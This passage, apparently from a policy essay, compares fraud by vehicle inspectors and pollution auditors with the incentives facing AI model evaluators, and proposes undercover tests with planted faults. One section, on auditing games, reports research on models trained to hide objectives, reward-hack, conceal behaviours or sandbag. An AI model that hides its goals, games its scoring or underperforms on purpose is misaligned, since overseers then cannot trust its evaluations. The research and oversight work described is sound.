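An effect of one failing car in 100 is small and, on its own, weak evidence of a drift towards passing. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) offers an explanation based on competition between inspection firms in Chile. The government there decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. Between 2013 and 2024 it added firms in 13 areas, mainly because the number of vehicles had grown. In over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, a new competitor raised the chance of passing at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose from 90% to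 about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. Fine-particle pollution in those areas rose by about 20%.

The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues argue that most American stations already had rivals when economists studied them, so another made hardly any difference. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they found almost no effect either.

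The Chilean result also helps separate the effect of choosing an inspector from the effect of paying one. Drivers in the monopoly areas still paid the firm that inspected them and still wanted to pass, but they couldn't choose another firm. This suggests that letting clients choose their evaluator does more harm than letting them pay for it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a monopoly firm also has more to lose if the government revokes its concession.

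The remaining premise is that false passes rarely come to light. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 audits of stations in 2010, some of them covert. These audits and customers' complaints led it to revoke the licences of 66 stations and suspend those of 109 others. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from studies in California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. These figures are rough and come from an older kind of test, but the 175 penalised stations, out of some 11,000, could hardly account for even a 20% rate.

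### How an employer's habits reach its inspectors

An evaluator is an organisation, but individual people carry out its tests. An overseer who finds a lenient vehicle inspector needs to know whether the leniency comes from the inspector or the garage. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) investigated this by following inspectors who worked at more than one garage.

Pierce and Snyder had data on over three million emissions tests from 2003 and 2004 in a large northern US state. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 worked at two or more stations, and they did about 868,000 of the tests. For each of these inspectors, Pierce and Snyder estimated how lenient a station was from the results of the other inspectors there, adjusting for the cars they tested. They then measured how the inspector's pass rate changed from one station to another. An inspector who moved to a station with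 a pass rate 10 percentage points higher raised their own by about 1.8 points, almost at once.

Inspectors moved a little under a fifth of the way towards their new employer's habits. The effect was stronger at large stations and corporate chains, and weaker for inspectors who did the most tests. Pierce and Snyder warn that inspectors were not assigned to stations at random, because lenient inspectors may look for lenient employers, and that inspectors may also influence stations. If the estimate is roughly right, banning a lenient inspector leaves some of the leniency at the station, and closing the station lets its inspectors carry some of it to their next employer.

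Leniency may also help an inspector's career. In *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, Pierce and Snyder argue that inspectors who cheat keep their jobs longer because customers want leniency.

Inspectors can adjust quickly when the rules get stricter. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) reports that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which legitimate repairs could not explain.

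### The Gujarat experiment

These studies observed existing markets, so their conclusions depend on the cars or the inspectors being comparable. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead changed the rules for a random half of a market and compared the two halves.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state pollution board. The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they could lose the certificate for an inaccurate report.

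The factories, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 of them in the old scheme and put 233 in a new one, which differed in four ways:

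- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

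Late in the second year, the colleges also ran back-checks, measuring pollution at a sample of factories in the old scheme whose auditors did not know that this might happen. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An invented reading just under the limit passes the factory without looking suspiciously clean.

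Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings met the limit 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Duflo and colleagues treat this gap as the rate of false compliance reports. The new scheme cut that rate by about 80%, but readings still bunched below the particle limit more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at factories in the new scheme than at those in the old one. The same firms gave more honest reports when the factory had not chosen or paid them and someone might check their work, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the new scheme.

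The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the pollution board's practice of using its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mostly against factories far over the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the old scheme account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

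Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing more work. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

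Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint that two of the parts, pay for accuracy and back-checks, each had an effect. Reported pollution in the new scheme jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. In the old scheme, auditors who had recently had a back-check at one factory also became more accurate at others, perhaps because they realised that it could happen again.

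A second experiment in Gujarat sent government inspectors to a random group of factories about four times a year instead of twice. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, gives preliminary results showing more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. More frequent inspections evidently weren't enough, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

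Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also point out that two years is a short time and that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Whether the argument applies to AI evaluators

No study like Hubbard's or the Gujarat experiment exists for AI evaluators, so the case that they have reason to pass their clients has to rest on their incentives. Those incentives differ between the research groups that test models today and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

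| | New York garages | AI research groups today | Illinois auditors from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the client choose? | Yes | Yes, and it can refuse to have a test at all | Yes, but it must hire someone |
| Does the client pay? | Yes, at a price the state sets | Sometimes | It may, but not according to the result |
| Does the client want a pass? | Nearly always | In public, usually | Yes, since the state gets a copy of the report |
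| Would a false pass come to light? | Seldom | Unknown, since nobody checks routinely | Probably not, since the auditor need not keep its papers |

The research groups differ from garages most in how they are funded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assessment organisations generally get their money from philanthropy and from developers. Some non-profits refuse payment from developers, and governments fund their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has about £66 million a year. A group whose donors worry about dangerous AI may even have a reason to find danger.

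But an evaluator that takes no money still needs access to the model. Developers take part voluntarily and decide who gets access before release, how deep it goes and how long it lasts. It rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, write that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them access to future models. They know this pressure first-hand, but their account doesn't show that any evaluator gave in to it. If the Chilean evidence is a guide, refusing payment removes only the less important half of the problem, because the developer still chooses the evaluator.

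Losing a client is also more serious for an AI evaluator than for a garage. A garage has thousands of customers, so losing one matters little. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that offends one of them may lose access to a large share of those models.

According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators' contracts are confidential and negotiated case by case, and the public and regulators rarely see their terms on access and publication. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. Therefore, a reader of a favourable summary may not know who did the test, whether the developer paid, or whether the evaluator was free to publish a bad result.

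A driver whose car emits too much nitrogen oxide bears little of the harm, but a developer whose chatbot helps with a serious attack may face lawsuits and lose customers. The developer therefore has good reason to want an honest test, but less reason to want the results published honestly. It could ask for a frank private report and a mild public one. The evaluator would then feel most of the pressure over what it publishes, which is what everyone else relies on.

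Perhaps a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the most advanced AI models, at specialist non-profits and government institutes. This scarcity should give evaluators some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a respected outside test for deception or biological weapons has few to choose from. While testing is voluntary, however, the developer can go without. The Illinois law removes that option, which gives auditors more bargaining power but also creates a market that new firms will want to enter. In Chile a single competitor was enough to raise pass rates sharply, and in New York the newest stations responded most to competition. The first years of compulsory audits may therefore be the riskiest.

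A scheme like Gujarat's would change both who chooses the evaluator and who pays. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend only more research because the evidence is so limited. Random assignment would be awkward with so few evaluators, many of them specialists. For example, Apollo Research could not easily take over a biology test from SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to get to know a client. Longer random assignments would probably suit audits of company practices better than tests of single models, since several large audit firms could do much the same job.

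### How far reputation can discipline evaluators

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that an evaluator depends on its reputation. A developer hires a respected outside group because governments, journalists and customers will believe the result. If people found out that the group gave false passes, its results would be worthless to clients. This reply is stronger for AI than for vehicle inspection, because an AI developer is partly paying for credibility, while a garage's customers just need a certificate, whatever the garage's reputation for accuracy.

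There is some evidence that reputation can keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues note that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seemed to command higher prices. They also expect reputation to work better where a few firms dominate, as in AI evaluation, because each firm has more to lose. But the Gujarat auditors still falsified a large share of their readings, and Duflo and colleagues point out that reporting in very concentrated US markets has not stayed reliable without oversight. Credit rating, which three agencies dominate, is one example. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that bond ratings rose when the third agency entered the market.

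An evaluator also has a reputation among its clients, who may value leniency instead. Californian drivers learned from a few inspections which garages were lenient. Hubbard mentions that regulators there kept garages' failure rates from being published, so customers could not look up the most lenient one. Publishing AI evaluators' pass rates would show the public which evaluators were lenient, but it would also help developers find an easy audit.

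Reputation also depends on people finding out about bad evaluations. If an AI evaluator passes a dangerous model and nothing happens, its record looks as good as that of an evaluator who tested properly. Even when a model does cause harm, the evaluator can say that its tests didn't cover the failure or that the developer later changed the model, and it may be right. Developers and the public can prefer honest evaluators only if somebody can tell which ones are honest, and today hardly anyone has the access to do so.

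## Undercover tests with a known fault

In an undercover test, the overseer plants a fault, so it knows what result the evaluator should reach. Without that knowledge, it is hard to judge whether an evaluator deserves its reputation. For example, if a garage certifies a car with a planted fault, that is a false pass even if the paperwork is in order.

The certificate still doesn't show whether the mechanic was careless or dishonest, but the garage can't get out of trouble by keeping convincing records.

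### How a covert vehicle audit works

US federal rules oblige states with emissions inspection programmes to test their stations in this way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality assurance* section (40 CFR 51.363), which dates from 1992, lists what the tests must include and leaves the details to the states. A single run might go like this:

1. A state mechanic plants a fault. On a newer car, the easiest kind is one that the car's own computer detects and stores, so that any inspector who plugs in a reader will see it.
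2. The mechanic tests the car, confirms that it fails, and writes down its condition and what was done to it.
3. An official creates a record for the car in the state's inspection database, so that nothing looks odd when the station enters the number plate.
4. A driver takes the car to the station, asks for an inspection, pays the normal price and keeps the paperwork.
5. The mechanic tests the car again to show that the fault is still there. Otherwise, the station could say that the fault had cleared itself on the way.
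6. An investigator compares the certificate with the data that the station sent to the state, and puts everything in a file.

The federal rule does not include the retest in step 5, but a state would struggle to win a contested case without one. The rule requires documentation "sufficient for building a legal case", including records of the vehicle's condition and preparation. It also requires the state to train its auditors in gathering evidence and in administrative law, although temporary staff who only drive the cars can be exempt.

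Every year, a state must make at least as many undercover visits as it has inspectors, though it doesn't have to test every inspector. Each station that also does repairs must get at least one visit. If the station fails the car on tailpipe emissions, the driver buys the repair and brings the car back for a second test. The second test catches stations that honestly fail a car, sell a repair that doesn't work, and then pass the car.

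Two other requirements are meant to stop stations from learning to recognise covert cars and inspecting them more carefully than others. The faults must cover everything the programme inspects, including the emissions test, the fuel-vapour system and the emission control parts, in cars with different types of engine technology. The state must also have enough cars and drivers to rotate both frequently.

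The state also needs permission, because tampering with a car's emission controls is normally illegal. The US Environmental Protection Agency's archived page *Inspection & Maintenance (I/M)* links to a 1999 memo that state agencies must complete before they may legally tamper with cars for covert audits.

Formal discipline takes much longer than the undercover visit. California's Bureau of Automotive Repair reported in a 2022 review of its own work that formal discipline took an average of 509 days in 2021–22, down from 808 four years earlier. The bureau's investigation took 94 of those days, and most of the rest went to lawyers, hearings and final orders.

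### How many tests an overseer needs

Suppose an evaluator passes a share q of the systems it should fail. If the overseer sends it k such systems and the results are independent, the evaluator correctly fails all of them with probability (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>. The overseer therefore catches at least one false pass with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

Two undercover tests give the overseer a 96% chance of catching an evaluator that passes 80% of failing systems. If the evaluator passes only 10% of them, the overseer needs 29 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

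A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an evaluator correctly fails the systems in all ten undercover tests. If q were 26%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level the overseer can only conclude that q is no higher than 26%. For more than a handful of tests, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Undercover tests | Chance of a catch if q = 10% | Chance of a catch if q = 80% | Highest q that a clean record leaves open (95% confidence) |
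|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 78% |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 29 | 95% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 5% |

A few tests can expose an evaluator that passes nearly every system, but it takes dozens to show that one is reliable. An overseer with a small budget can pool test results across evaluators. If five evaluators get ten tests each and none issues a false pass, their average q is probably below 6%, though one of them could be much worse.

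The overseer usually learns less from real tests than the formula implies. If a garage recognises half of the covert cars and inspects those properly, a q of 10% looks like 5%, and the overseer needs 59 tests instead of 29. Results may not be independent either. If a mechanic doesn't know how to check for a fuel-vapour leak, ten cars with that leak will produce ten false passes but reveal only one gap in the mechanic's training. Varying the faults helps with both problems.

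A single false pass can also be an honest mistake, so the overseer can first have several competent inspectors check the car and count how often they miss the fault. If careful inspectors miss it 5% of the time, the chance of three or more misses in ten tests is only about 1%. A station that misses it three times almost certainly has a problem, though the problem could be incompetence rather than dishonesty.

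### What undercover cars have found

In 2002, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly selected test centres in Mexico City. Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, recounts that six of the seven gave them a certificate in return for an extra "tip" of between $5 and $40. The official fee a year later was about $16. The technicians wouldn't explain how they did it, but assured the reporters it wouldn't harm the engine.

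Seven is a small sample out of about 80 centres. Even so, if the reporters chose them at random, it is very unlikely that fewer than about 40% of centres would have sold a certificate. Oliva's analysis of test records also points to widespread cheating. But because the reporters paid for their passes, they measured how many centres would take a bribe, which may differ from how many would pass a dirty car without one.

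In Ohio, by contrast, none of 308 covert audits produced a false pass, according to Ohio EPA's *Ohio E-Check Annual Report* for 2023. Taken at face value, that puts q below 1%.

These audits may be weaker evidence than they appear. The report's table lists all 308 as visits with a car set to fail, but its text describes 143 of them as camera audits, which may not have involved a planted car. If they didn't, there were only 165 real tests, which puts the limit on q at nearly 2%. Ohio EPA also used only three cars. Without the camera audits, the 23 full-service stations got about five visits each, so an average station would have inspected at least one of the cars twice in a year, and an inspector could have recognised it.

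Ohio's full-service stations also have less reason to cheat. One contractor runs all of them for the state, so an unhappy driver can't switch to a competitor's full-service station. The 45 private repair shops in the programme are more like the garages in New York, and they got 49 visits that were not camera audits. Even with no false passes in those 49 tests, q could be as high as 6%.

California has far more stations, and most of its published figures are about penalties. The Bureau of Automotive Repair hires contractors to drive its undercover cars. Its 2022 review says these operations have historically produced most of its citations, which are formal notices of a violation, often with a fine. The bureau issued 2,243 citations in 2017–18 and 943 in 2021–22. Improper test procedure was the most common violation, so the undercover cars seem to catch careless stations as well as dishonest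 ones.

The bureau attributes the drop in citations to better behavior by stations, and credits a new inspection system whose data made improper tests easier to spot. But it also says it had trouble keeping contractors willing to go into stations during the pandemic, so it may have caught fewer violations because it checked less often. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the number of undercover visits and the share that ended in a false pass.

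The *Data analysis and reporting* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every state, including California, to tell the federal government each year how many covert audits it ran with a car set to fail, how many ended in a false pass, how many inspectors and stations it suspended as a result, and how many covert cars and drivers it had. In the slides *2026 Smog Check Performance Report and United States Environmental Protection Agency Report*, Gee (2026), a bureau engineer, refers anyone who wants California's copy to the state's Air Resources Board. An overseer of AI evaluators should routinely publish the same counts, because the number of catches is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

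### Twenty fake products and a gas-powered alarm clock

Undercover tests also work on evaluators who mostly read documents, as many auditors of AI companies will. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran two such tests at about the same time.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test of Energy Star, a government label for appliances that use little energy. Investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox, and submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2, and had not responded about the other 3 when the investigation ended.

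It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Officials told the investigators that the clock's energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. A "room air cleaner" passed too, although the picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

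Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. It approved 14 of the other 16 and never responded about the remaining 2. Among the 4, it rejected a fan and a light bulb after following up on the third-party requirement. It approved the air cleaner after accepting an email in which the fake company vouched for its own product, and it never responded about a string of lights. Four products are too few for a precise comparison, but in both rejections officials had looked beyond what the applicant told them.

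The investigators had given every product figures that met the standard, so a reviewer who checked each form against the limits would have been right to approve most of them. The test therefore showed that the programme had promised the public efficient products without arranging for anyone to measure them. It was weaker evidence that the reviewers were dishonest or even careless, except perhaps in the case of the alarm clock.

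Officials replied that they also tested products already on sale, and GAO did not examine those checks. The test seems to have had an effect. Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, reports that the programme began revamping its standards and certification after the embarrassing report. The test doesn't explain all of the changes, though, since the EPA had published a plan for more independent testing in December 2009, three months before the report.

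### The ethics boards

The other test was of institutional review boards, the committees that must approve medical research on people before it starts. Some are independent businesses that researchers pay for a review, so they are in a similar position to private AI auditors.

Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* how GAO investigators invented a medical device company and a surgical product to help women heal after an operation. They forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher and sent their proposal to three ethics review boards. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators based the product on one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn from the market, so they had good reason to think a board should object.

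One board approved the proposal unanimously after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". The other two asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One of them wanted the results of the animal tests that the proposal mentioned. Afterwards, an employee of one board called the proposal "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

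The two strict boards had the same documents as the board that approved the proposal and did roughly what a review board is supposed to do, which shows that a competent reviewer could see the fault. The board that approved the proposal also accepted a claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, which it could have checked by searching a public database.

One out of three is a nearly useless estimate of the share of boards that are lax. Even if the investigators had chosen the boards at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But they picked three that asked for less paperwork than others, and such boards may well be more lenient than average.

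Kutz's investigators also tested the government's registry by registering a fictitious review board online with the Department of Health and Human Services. The department listed the board in its directory without any human contact. A real company then sent the board a proposal involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired about its services. Officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual. California's registry of AI auditors would be an obvious candidate for the same test when it opens, and inventing an auditor is much cheaper than training a faulty model.

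### Choosing a fault that an honest evaluator would find

As with appliances, the overseer of an AI evaluator first has to decide what the evaluator promised to do. A planted fault is a fair test of honesty only if the promised procedure would reveal it. If an evaluator promised to send 200 hacking requests and the model's only fault is that it lies about its own training, an honest evaluator will pass the model. The overseer might then wrongly conclude that the evaluator cheated, when the test had actually found a limit of the method.

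In the earlier example, a chatbot passes if it helps with at most 4 of 200 hacking requests. An overseer could ask the developer to train a copy to be less careful. How much a pass reveals depends on the size of the fault. A copy that helps with 5% of such requests would pass about 3% of proper tests by luck. A copy that helps with 10% would pass fewer than one in 100,000, so a pass would be very strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

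The overseer should then have two or three trusted testers run the promised procedure to confirm that the copy fails. The developer then submits the copy to the evaluator under a normal contract, as if considering it for release.

If the evaluator made up its results, it will probably report a pass, since it can't know that this model is worse than the others. It will probably also report a pass if it tested an older, safer version, or wrote only blunt requests that the copy still refuses. The developer's server logs can help tell these cases apart, and the developer has no reason to alter them here because it is helping the overseer.

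Some of the submissions should be safe models. An evaluator that fails everything would pass every undercover test with a planted fault, even though its reports would be worthless. Including safe models also stops the evaluator from assuming that a model is faulty because the job seems suspiciously ordinary and comes from a familiar developer.

A planted model tests only the evaluator, because the developer has to take part in the test. It can't expose a false pass that happens because a developer gives the evaluator a safer version than the public gets.

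The same idea could work for audits of company practices. A developer could leave a gap in its files, such as a release with no record that the safety committee had read the test results, and the overseer could see whether the auditor reports it. A real lapse may serve instead of an invented one if the developer privately tells the overseer about it before the annual audit. The overseer then only has to check whether the auditor's report mentions it.

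### Auditing games

AI researchers already plant faults in models to test their own methods of investigation. In these exercises, called auditing games, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and others try to find out what it is.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic scoring system that developers use in training, including by exploiting the system's supposed errors. The model learned from invented documents that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also learned not to admit to this objective.

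Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that had access to the model's internal parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

The game shows that a developer can plant a fault that is specific, lasting and hard to notice in normal use. But the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, so it was not an undercover test. An evaluator that thinks the job is routine may search less thoroughly.

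The fourth team's failure shows a risk in using such models to check evaluators' honesty. Nobody suggests that this team cheated. It had the sort of access that many outside evaluators get, and that wasn't enough. If an overseer had secretly given this model to an evaluator who could only send it questions, the overseer would have recorded a false pass and learned very little about the evaluator's honesty.

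Researchers have since built larger sets of test models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country, which the models do not disclose when asked. How easily investigators could find a behaviour depended a good deal on how the researchers had trained it into the model. An overseer could therefore choose faults known to be easy or hard to find.

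*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, studied a fault that is harder to detect, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and the investigators couldn't reliably tell which ones did. A fault like this would be a poor choice for an undercover test, at least until there is a standard procedure for finding it.

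Most of the models in these games have faults that are too subtle for this purpose. An overseer who wants to catch fabrication or gross carelessness needs a model with a much more obvious fault, such as a chatbot that gives in to one disguised request in ten. Judging by the games, developers could make one without much trouble.

### Failing transcripts in a grader's work

Planting transcripts takes less work than planting a model. Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 saved replies for its grader to read. The overseer adds 100 unmarked replies that experts agree are harmful, keeps the only list of them, and later counts how many the grader labelled safe. The evaluator could run the same check itself as quality control, but it would then know that a check was under way and could quietly drop a bad result.

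This gives far more data than planted models do. If the grader catches all 100 replies, it probably misses fewer than 3% of replies of that kind. Showing the same with whole models would have taken about 100 separate undercover tests. But if the grader is an AI model, it may make the same mistake on every reply in the same style. The 100 replies should therefore vary in subject, length and style, for the same reason that covert cars need different faults.

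The overseer must also remove the planted replies before anyone calculates the final score, or a safe model could fail because of them.

On its own, this checks only the grading. An evaluator that grades honestly might still have tested the wrong version or sent too few requests. With the developer's help, the overseer could check for these too. The developer's server could answer 10 of the 200 hacking requests with harmful replies written in advance, which should be enough to push the chatbot over its limit of 4. An evaluator that still reports a pass has either not sent the requests, not read the answers properly, or left them out of the report.

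This would not require training a faulty model or changing the real one, but the prepared replies would have to resemble the model's normal style. Ten answers in a noticeably different voice would reveal the test to the evaluator, just as government number plates would give away a covert car.

### Obstacles, and what an overseer could do about them

The most basic difficulty is that AI evaluators run few tests. An average Californian station inspects about 1,500 cars a year, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair, so nobody would notice five covert cars, or one in 300. An AI evaluator might test a dozen important models in a year, so adding 29 planted ones is not feasible.

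Planting two models might be feasible. According to the formula, this would very probably catch an evaluator that passes almost everything, but would usually miss one that passes one failing system in ten. Overseers would have to accept this limit, or use planted transcripts for finer measurements and pool the results from several evaluators. Even rare tests may have some deterrent value if evaluators believe their next job could be a test.

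Evaluators might also recognise the planted model. People in the field know which companies build the most advanced systems and roughly when the next one is due, so a powerful new model from an unknown developer would attract attention at once. An overseer can't invent a company with a data centre the way the GAO invented four appliance makers, so the model has to come through a real developer. Developers produce many intermediate versions before a release, and an evaluator used to receiving several of them has no strong reason to suspect one more.

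Public sets such as *AuditBench* would be a bad source of planted models for the same reason. Evaluators can download and study them, and would eventually know them as well as Ohio's three cars. The overseer would need new faults, each known to only a few people at the developer. A developer that wants its evaluator to do well could still warn it, so the overseer should run the tests with different developers and compare the results.

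Training a faulty copy of an existing model costs little compared with building the model. The evaluator's time is a larger concern, because evaluators are scarce and a planted model could take up weeks they would otherwise spend on a real one. The overseer or the developer should at least pay the normal fee. Inserting prepared replies into a real evaluation avoids most of the waste, because the evaluator is testing a real model anyway.

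Undercover tests can also damage trust. Non-profit groups that test models voluntarily may resent learning that a developer deceived them, and some may stop testing. It would make sense to start with the auditors that the law will require, since they are selling a service.

Contracts could also get in the way. An evaluator's agreement with a developer may require the developer to describe the model accurately, which a planted model would violate. The simplest remedy is for evaluators to agree in advance, as a condition of a licence or contract, that some of their jobs may be undercover tests. Like every garage in a state programme, they would know that tests happen but not when.

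The agreement should also say what happens if the evaluator finds something alarming. An honest evaluator that discovers a dangerous fault may want to warn the government or the public, so the overseer needs to reveal that this was a test as soon as the evaluator reports its result, and before anyone publishes it.

Legal permission is the obstacle an overseer is least able to solve by itself. Coast IRB, the board that approved the fake surgical product, said it had discovered on 6 March 2009 that the proposal was fraudulent and broke federal and state law, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. An article in Applied Clinical Trials defending the board accused the GAO of extensive mail and wire fraud. Coast still announced in April that it would close once other boards had taken over its trials, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake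 protocol in federal sting*.

The GAO was working for Congress, and an AI overseer without such backing would have less protection. The developer would also be at risk in Illinois, where the law forbids it to make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Planting a gap in its files or falsely describing a model could come close to breaking that law. A model trained to help with real attacks would also be dangerous if it leaked.

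The last risk is fairly easy to reduce. The planted model can stay on the developer's computers, and its fault can involve requests that look forbidden but are harmless, such as requests to attack software that nobody uses any more. To reduce the other risks, a legislature would have to authorise the tests and protect developers who cooperate, much as the EPA's memo lets a state mechanic disable a car's emission controls. Illinois, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have not included such a provision, but it need not be long, since the requirements for covert audits in the federal rule for cars take up less than a page.

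## Searching test records for signs of faking

An overseer without the legal authority to run undercover tests can still examine the results that evaluators have recorded. This analysis covers every test on file instead of a handful of visits, and it requires only the evaluator's data. But the overseer doesn't know the right answer for any particular test, so it has to work out how cheating would change the results and look for those changes.

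### Donor cars in Mexico City

Oliva searched emissions test records from Mexico City, where in 2003 most cars had to pass a test twice a year at one of 80 licensed centres. A technician typed in the car's details, but the exhaust readings went straight from the testing machine to the computer and could not be typed in. To pass a dirty car, a bribed technician needed real exhaust from a clean one. Usually, the technician tested another customer's clean car a second time and recorded the second result under the dirty car's number plate.

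This leaves a trace. Two tests of the same car give similar readings, while two different cars usually give different ones. Here is an invented morning in one lane:

| Time | Car in the record | Hydrocarbons (ppm) | Carbon monoxide (%) | Nitrogen oxide (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 1994, four cylinders | 148 | 0.92 | 1,120 |
| 10:14 | 2001, four cylinders | 41 | 0.12 | 305 |
| 10:18 | 1986, eight cylinders | 43 | 0.11 | 312 |
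| 10:21 | 1989, six cylinders | 40 | 0.12 | 298 |
| 10:33 | 1997, four cylinders | 97 | 0.55 | 760 |

The 2001 car probably supplied the exhaust for the two old cars tested after it. An old eight-cylinder car might be that clean, but it would be odd for three such different cars, tested within seven minutes, to match on every gas.

Some neighbouring cars will match by luck in the records of 1.6 million vehicles, so Oliva asked whether each reading at a centre resembled the one before it more than it should. For each gas, the test estimates this equation:

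r<sub>t</sub> = γ r<sub>t−1</sub> + βx<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reading for one car, r<sub>t−1</sub> is the reading for the car before it in the same lane, x<sub>t</sub> is a list of controls, and e<sub>t</sub> is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient γ measures how much a car's reading moves with the previous car's. If γ is 0.1 and the previous car's reading was 100 ppm higher, this car's reading will on average be 10 ppm higher. At an honest centre γ should be zero, because the previous car has no effect on this one's exhaust.

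The controls are needed because similar cars can arrive together, for example when a taxi firm sends its whole fleet on a Monday morning. They include the car's make, engine size, age, mileage and type of use, along with the time of day and the week. They also include the lane, since a badly calibrated machine would affect every car tested there. Oliva also controlled for readings taken at about the same time in neighbouring lanes, because a fleet would spread across several lanes and make their readings similar, while a donor car affects readings only in its own lane.

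The statistical test assumes that the donor car's own emissions test comes directly before the tests it supplies, in the same lane. It also assumes that, after the controls, any hidden reason for a car's emissions is unrelated to the recorded or hidden features of the car before it. A centre could evade detection by keeping a clean car, perhaps the technician's, and using it for one briber at a time. That car would have no emissions test of its own on file, so the briber's reading would not resemble the one before it. The statistical test would detect the fraud only if the centre used the car for two or more bribers in a row.

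Oliva took a random sample of the same size from each centre and tested whether γ was zero for all four measured gases together. The test rejected that hypothesis at the 5% level for 63 of the 80 centres. If every centre had been honest, it would have rejected it for about four by chance.

Three further checks support the result:

- Oliva shuffled the order of the tests within each centre, lane, day and shift, and compared the differences between neighbouring readings before and after. By this method, 75 of the 80 centres had too many near-matches.
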